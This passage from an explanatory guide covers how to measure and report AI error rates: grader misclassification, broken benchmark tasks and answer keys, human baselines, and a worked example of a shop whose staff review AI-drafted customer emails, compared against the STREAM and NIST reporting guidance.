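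The correction is more useful for common classes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar. The researchers applied the correction to its verdicts on 65,704 pairs and used a bootstrap that allowed for uncertainty about both the papers and the grader. With only 94 dissimilar pairs checked, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 9%, so a check of this size would be nearly useless for a class that makes up 0.1% of cases.

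The correction also can't recover failures when the grader reports none, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that took orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automated quality check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The check that decided whether a conversation passed missed defects partly because of how the grading was organised. A language model that graded the agent noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check did not use these notes and covered only crashes and a few predefined errors. The test conversations deliberately included many difficult situations, so the check might miss a smaller share of defects in ordinary use.

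Human graders miss defects too. When two people independently labelled 80 of the agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They disagreed on 8, and in 7 of those, one of them had missed a real defect. An evaluator who treats one person's labels as the truth may therefore misjudge the automated grader.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the correction can make comparisons between models worse. When a grader's sensitivity is only slightly above its false-positive rate, the formula divides by the small difference between them, which magnifies any error. A grader may also be much better at judging one model's answers than another's.

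On biology questions, for example, Mistral Large's acceptance rate was 38 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when it graded Qwen 2.5 7B. When it graded Gemma 3 12B, the difference was only 9 points and the interval included zero, so the grader may have done no better than chance. Fiedler found a case in which using the same grader error rates for two models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. Evaluators should check the grader separately on each model they compare, even though this takes more work.

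### Failures that belong to the test

Sometimes a grader's instructions are wrong, so it makes errors even when it follows them perfectly. According to OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the 731 public tasks in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents reviewed these, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

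Some tests check for details the instructions never mention, so they reject working code. Other tests check too little and accept incomplete solutions. The engineers found this second problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents found it in 4.1%. The deeper reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so the rest may include more broken tasks.

Models can pass broken tasks, so it would be wrong to correct a model's score by assuming that it failed all of them. The best pass rate on these tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of that score, so at least a third of the broken tasks must have counted as passes.

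The best model's recorded failure rate was 19.7%. Its failure rate on sound tasks could be anywhere from zero, if all those failures were on broken tasks, to 28% (19.7 ÷ 70), if none were. To find the true figure, an evaluator has to remove the broken tasks and recalculate the score.

Answer keys can also be wrong. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian medical rules. An answer counted as right only if it matched the key exactly, so the scorer rejected "the entire limb" because the key was "entire_limb". It also rejected a range of numbers because the dash was the wrong length.

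Epstein had the models choose from a list of options on the questions with this problem. In the main set of changes, which covered nine questions, the number of cases where a model was wrong both with and without being shown the relevant rule fell from 168 to 77. The correction doesn't explain all of that drop, because recognising an answer in a list is also easier than producing one.

A question about acute rheumatic fever had a more serious error. Epstein had taken the answer from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline changed in 2020. The scorer marked 19 models wrong for giving the current answer and 8 right for giving the old one. Correcting the answer key changed each model's score by only 0.7 points.

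Small errors like this can still decide whether a model passes. GPT-6 Astra Pro got 127 of 137 scored questions right, or 92.7%, with a Wilson interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. Epstein raised the pass mark from 90% to 95% after seeing earlier results. The interval includes 95%, so the result is undecided. If the keys were wrong for two of the questions the model was marked right on, the whole interval would fall below 95% and the model would fail. Epstein wrote all the keys himself, and nobody has independently reviewed them yet.

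A developer who rereads only the recorded failures will find correct work that the test rejected but miss bad work that it accepted, so every correction will lower the defect rate. It is fairer to check a random sample of the passes as well, ideally before anyone knows which model produced them.

### Comparing a system with people

A human baseline is the defect rate of people's work on the same tasks, judged by the same grader. Without one, it can be hard to tell whether a high defect rate is due to a poor system, a strict grader or a difficult job. In METR's study of code changes, for example, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

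AusClinBench has no such baseline. The models correctly answered 56% of its questions about authority to prescribe subsidised medicines, and Epstein says nobody can yet call this better or worse than clinical practice. If experienced doctors also scored 56%, the likely explanations would include confusing questions and wrong answer keys, whereas the models' errors would be harder to excuse if doctors scored 95%.

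A baseline has its own sampling error. METR's 68% comes from 47 pieces of code, so if these were independent decisions, the interval would run from about 54% to 80%. Graders may also treat work by people and models differently. Zhao notes that language models can favour their own outputs when grading, and people may mark down anything that sounds machine-written. Blinded grading can reduce this bias, but the evaluator should still check the graders' accuracy on both human and model work.

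The comparison can be unfair if people are allowed to revise their work and the model isn't. Suppose 25% of letters by the housing association's staff have a defect in the first draft, but only 4% do after the writer rereads them and a colleague checks them. The model gets one attempt, and 20% of its drafts are defective. Comparing 20% with 4% makes the model look five times worse than the staff, although its first drafts are slightly better than theirs.

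To compare writing ability, the association should compare first drafts with first drafts, or give the model's drafts the same rereading and checks that people's letters get. But if it plans to send the model's letters without review, 20% against 4% is the right comparison, because those are the defect rates in the letters tenants would receive under each option. In either case, it should record the time people spend on revision.

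People can be at a disadvantage too, for example if they have to work from memory while the model searches the web. In AusClinBench's main test, the models were at a disadvantage because they had no sources, while Australian doctors have prescribing software that supplies most of the details about subsidised medicines. When Epstein let ten models search the web in July 2026, all of them improved, to between 84% and 95% accuracy. A fair test of whether a model could do this part of a doctor's work would give the model and the doctor the sources each would normally use.

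## Writing the report, with a worked example

In this invented example, an online appliance shop uses a language model to draft replies to customers' emails, and staff review each draft before sending it. In a batch of 500 drafts with 10 factual claims each, the reviewers find 240 faulty claims spread across 150 drafts.

### From the reviewers' log to defect rates

The reviewers' log has one row for each faulty claim. Three of the 240 rows might look like this:

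| Reply | Faulty claim | Severity | Repair time | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Calls the shop's app by its old name | Minor | 2 minutes | Outdated template |
| 17 | Gives too low a fee for a home repair | Major | 10 minutes | Unknown |
| 203 | Says a recalled heater is safe to use | Critical | 20 minutes | Unknown |

The severity class depends on what happens if nobody corrects the claim. A customer can still find the app under its new name, so that defect is minor. The wrong fee is major because a customer may book a repair they would otherwise have refused, though the shop can refund them later. The heater could start a fire, so the third defect is critical. The example uses the same repair time for every defect in a class to keep the arithmetic simple.

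To count replies instead of claims, the reviewers put each defective reply in the class of its worst defect. Reply 17 contains two faulty claims but counts as one defective reply, in the major class.

| Severity | Faulty claims | Share of 5,000 claims | Replies, by worst defect | Share of 500 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 180 | 3.6% | 100 | 20% |
| Major | 54 | 1.1% | 44 | 8.8% |
| Critical | 6 | 0.1% | 6 | 1.2% |
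| All | 240 | 4.8% | 150 | 30% |

The shop could correctly report that 4.8% of claims are faulty (240 ÷ 5,000) or that 30% of replies have a defect (150 ÷ 500). It could also report that 10% of replies have a major or critical defect (50 ÷ 500), or that 1.2% have a critical one (6 ÷ 500). The 20% in the minor row covers only replies whose worst defect is minor. The share with any minor defect is higher, because some replies, such as number 17, have both minor and more serious defects.

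If faulty claims were independent, about 39% of ten-claim replies would have at least one (1 − 0.952^10). The actual share is 30% because the faults cluster, with an average of 1.6 faulty claims per defective reply.

With 6 critical replies in 500, the 95% interval for the critical rate is about 0.4% to 2.6% by the exact method. If the shop sends 10,000 replies a month, the model could be drafting about 40 to 260 with a critical defect.

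### Review and repair time

The repair times in the log add up to 17 hours.

| Severity | Defects | Minutes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 180 | 2 | 6 hours |
| Major | 54 | 10 | 9 hours |
| Critical | 6 | 20 | 2 hours |
| All | 240 | | 17 hours |

Major defects make up less than a quarter of the total but take more than half of the repair time.

The reviewers also spend 3 minutes reading each of the 500 drafts, including the 350 with nothing wrong, which takes 25 hours. Review and repair together take 42 hours, or about 5 minutes per reply. Staff would need 15 minutes to write each reply unaided, or 125 hours for the batch, so the model saves 83 hours, about two-thirds of the work.

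The model would stop saving time if each review took about 13 minutes. These figures assume that staff send their own replies unchecked. If a colleague normally spends 3 minutes reading each of those replies, the unaided work takes 150 hours, and the model saves 108 of those hours.

### One template and half the defects

The log's last column shows that 120 of the 180 minor defects come from one template that still has the app's old name. Correcting the name there would remove half of the 240 defects and lower the share of faulty claims from 4.8% to 2.4%.

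How far the share of defective replies falls depends on how many replies have the old name as their only defect. Fifty replies have a major or critical defect, so they stay defective after the change. The 60 minor defects that remain could all be in those 50 replies or could be spread over 60 others, so the share would fall from 30% to between 10% and 22%. The exact figure can be calculated from the log. For example, if 80 replies contain the old name and no other defect, the share falls to 14%.

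The shop could truthfully say it had halved its defects, but repair time would fall only from 17 hours to 13. The share of replies with a major or critical defect would stay at 10%, so a customer with a recalled heater would be no safer.

The published rate should still be 30%, because that is the result for the version the reviewers tested. The shop can mention the expected improvement separately and replace that estimate with a measured rate after it tests the new version.

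### Defects the reviewers missed

The log contains only the defects that reviewers found. If reviewers catch 90% of major defects and the log has 54, the true total is 54 ÷ 0.9 = 60, so about 6 major defects reached customers. The 10% miss rate applies to all 60 defects, so taking 10% of the 54 in the log gives an answer that is slightly too low, 5.4.

If the 90% comes from a test in which reviewers found 45 of 50 planted major errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. The number of escaped major defects could then be from 2 to 15.

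Reviewers corrected six critical defects. If they also catch 90% of critical defects, there is roughly an even chance that they missed at least one and it reached a customer. This gives the shop a good reason to have a second person check every reply about product safety, even though this would barely change the overall defect rate.

### The parts of the published report

A report on the batch could have nine parts, in this order.

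| Part | Entry for the 500 replies |
|---|---|
| System and version | The model's name and version, the prompt and templates in use on 1 September, and the help pages the model can search. The report covers drafts before review. |
| Cases and exclusions | A random sample of 520 emails from September, one per customer. The model passed 20 of these to staff without writing a draft, and the rates exclude them. |
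| Unit | One reply. The secondary unit is one factual claim, with 10 in each reply. |
| Severity | The table of faulty claims and replies in each class, with a definition and an example for each. |
| Repair cost | 17 hours of repair and 25 hours of review, from a timer in the reviewers' email software. |
| Shared causes | One outdated template caused 120 minor defects. The shop has found no common cause for the other 120. |
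| Escaped defects | About 6 major defects (plausible range 2 to 15). Reviewers found 45 of 50 planted errors. |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals of 26% to 34% for replies with any defect, 7.5% to 13% for major or critical defects, and 0.4% to 2.6% for critical ones. |
| Baseline | Staff take 15 minutes to write a reply unaided, or 125 hours for 500. Nobody has graded staff-written replies by the same rules. |

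If the 20 emails without a draft count as defects, the rate is 170 out of 520, or 33%. The severity part should include counts as well as percentages, so that readers can regroup the defects or apply their own weights.

The uncertainty part has no interval for the 4.8% rate of faulty claims. Treating the 5,000 claims as independent would give an interval of 4.2% to 5.4%, which is too narrow because the faults cluster within replies. The shop should either use a method that accounts for the clustering or leave the interval out and say why.

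The baseline in this report is enough for the shop to say that the model saves about two-thirds of the writing time. It doesn't show whether the model makes more mistakes than the staff, because nobody has checked 500 staff-written replies for old app names and wrong fees.

### Two headlines for the same batch

A journalist could summarise the report like this:

> AI gets nearly a third of customer emails wrong

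The number is right, but two-thirds of those replies had only minor defects, and staff reviewed all of them before sending. A reader who saw only the number would probably conclude that nearly a third of customers received bad advice.

The shop's marketing department could make the opposite mistake by saying "Our AI is 95% accurate". This is the share of correct claims, but customers receive whole replies, and the figure doesn't show that six drafts contained a critical error.

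A better headline would be:

> One in ten AI-drafted replies had a serious error before staff checked them

This headline gives the unit, the minimum severity and the stage at which defects were counted. The next sentence could add that staff corrected 150 of the 500 drafts, 100 of those only for minor mistakes, and that about six serious errors probably still reached customers.

If the shop planned to stop reviewing drafts, the critical error rate might belong in the headline, even though it is the smallest percentage in the report. Without review, roughly one customer in ten would receive a reply with a serious error, and one in 83 would receive a reply with a critical error.

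### What STREAM asks for

The most detailed published checklist for such reports is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), which was written for a different kind of testing. They propose 28 criteria for how AI developers should report benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) later applied the criteria to three developers' reports that predate STREAM.

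McCaslin and colleagues say that many of the same considerations apply in other fields, such as cybersecurity. The table compares their criteria with the nine parts of the shop's report.

| Part of the shop's report | What STREAM asks for |
|---|---|
| System and version | The version tested, whether it matches the released one, and which safeguards were on |
| Cases and exclusions | The number of test items, the size of the full test and how the evaluator chose any subset |
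| Unit | The type of item, the answer format and the scoring method |
| Severity | No severity classes, but suitable summary statistics such as the mean and maximum score |
| Repair cost | Nothing |
| Shared causes | Nothing directly, but results under different test conditions |
| Escaped defects | Nothing |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure, and the number of test runs |
| Baseline | Human performance and how the evaluator recruited the people, or a reason for having no human baseline |

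The gaps make sense because a weapons test measures how much a model could help a malicious person, so nobody plans to review and correct the answers. STREAM suggests reporting the maximum score because one dangerous answer can matter more than a harmless average. The shop could similarly print its worst draft, the one about the heater, in full.

STREAM also calls for several things that the shop's nine parts leave out, including an example test item, a measure of agreement between graders and any notable disagreements about what the results mean. The shop could add reviewer agreement to its severity part. If two reviewers often disagree about whether a wrong fee is major, readers should treat the 10% with more caution.

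The most useful thing to add from STREAM would be a decision rule. STREAM asks developers to state which scores would indicate that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those thresholds before the test. The shop could decide in advance to keep using the model only if it is confident that fewer than 2% of drafts have a critical defect. The batch doesn't establish this, because the interval extends to 2.6%. Without a limit set in advance, a manager could look at the observed 1.2% and declare it acceptable.

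Under STREAM, information counts only if it is in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the test. Under the same rule, the shop could not publish "10% serious errors" on one web page and its definition of "serious" on another. If developers have to withhold sensitive details, STREAM lets them show the details to an independent body and publish that body's statement. The shop could do this with its log, which contains customers' private messages.

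McCaslin and colleagues note that a report can satisfy STREAM even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough detail to see the flaws. Careless reviewers would lower the shop's published defect rate, but the result on planted errors would reveal their carelessness.

### What NIST's guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published a draft called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. They cover choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results.

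The draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. It also suggests that they consider publishing results for each test item alongside the totals, and describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. For the shop, this would mean publishing the log, or a version without personal details, as well as the severity table.

These practices would improve many published defect rates. But an automated benchmark has no reviewer who corrects the answers before use, so repair cost and escaped defects are outside the draft's main subject.

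*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, argues that the draft also needs more on severity. It recommends that evaluators report the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity as well as average performance.

The advice is based on a study of 14 AI models with more than 500 benchmark runs. In a simulated customer-service test, a language model checked transcripts of the agents' work against rules such as charging the correct amount. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model. Final accuracy scores would not have shown this, because a wrong refund counts the same as any other failure.

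They also recommend running each task several times. An agent that completes 70% of tasks may fail on the same 30% every time or on different tasks in each run. If the same tasks keep failing, a developer can look for a cause or avoid giving them to the agent, but if the failures vary between runs, any task might fail.

The shop's report doesn't separate these possibilities, because the model drafted each reply once. The shop could have the model draft 50 of the replies five times each. The old app name would probably appear every time, since it comes from a template, while the wrong repair fee might appear in only one draft out of five.

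The researchers recommend their own framework for measuring reliability and describe their findings as preliminary, but their case for reporting severity doesn't depend on the framework. They also say that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for assisting a person but not for acting alone.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft to advise outside organisations that test AI models. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The document recommends that evaluators define precisely what they are measuring, state what they have left out, and compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. It does not cover how to interpret the results.

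The document also warns that evaluators who automate their grading may end up measuring whatever a machine can easily score. At the shop, a program could check every fee against the price list but might be unable to recognise dangerous advice about a heater. The resulting defect rate would be precise about fees but leave out the most important defects.

There is less guidance on defects that reach customers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write in a NIST report that best practices, validated methods and common terminology for monitoring AI systems after deployment are nascent. For now, the shop would have to combine its own sources, such as planted errors, customer complaints and a second review of a random sample of sent replies.

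Companies that want to design their own tests may find a later NIST draft more useful than AI 800-2. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the August draft gives a four-stage method for building an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives. The shop's objectives could include repair time and escaped defects, even if no general benchmark measures them. NIST is also still working on other kinds of evaluation. In November it requested comments on its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence and "uplift" means how much an AI system adds to what people could already do.

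### Questions to ask about a bare percentage

Sometimes it isn't clear whether a high percentage is good or bad. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that AI models are generally about 50% accurate on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have both harmless and harmful uses. A chemist who needs reliable answers would count the wrong answers as defects, while someone who wants to prevent chemical attacks might count some of the correct ones.

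Someone who sees only a percentage can ask the following questions. The examples in the answers come from the shop's 500 replies.

1. What were the outputs supposed to do? A reply with the app's old name is defective if the shop requires current names, but not if it requires only that customers can follow the advice.
2. What is the percentage a share of? The same faults affect 4.8% of claims and 30% of replies.
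3. How serious did a defect have to be to count? Excluding minor defects cuts the rate from 30% to 10%, and counting only critical ones cuts it to 1.2%.
4. Which cases did the evaluator test, and which did they leave out? The 20 emails without a draft could raise the rate from 30% to 33%. If the shop had tested only complaints about faulty products, the rate might say little about its ordinary email.
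5. Did someone count the defects before or after review? About 10% of drafts had a serious defect, but only about 1% of the replies that customers received did.
6. Who found the defects, and how many did they miss? Less careful reviewers would have logged fewer defects and made the model look better.
7. How many defective outputs is the percentage based on? The 30% comes from 150 replies and is fairly precise. The 1.2% comes from six, and the true rate could be twice as high.
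8. How long do the defects take to find and fix, and who does the work? The shop's staff spend more time reading drafts than correcting them. If the shop sent the drafts unreviewed, its customers would have to find the mistakes.
9. Do many of the defects have the same cause? One change to a template would remove half of the shop's defects but none of the serious ones.
10. How would people have done on the same cases? The shop doesn't know, so the 30% can't show whether the model is better or worse than its staff.
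11. Is the tested version still in use? After the shop changes its model, prompt or templates, the old percentage may no longer apply.
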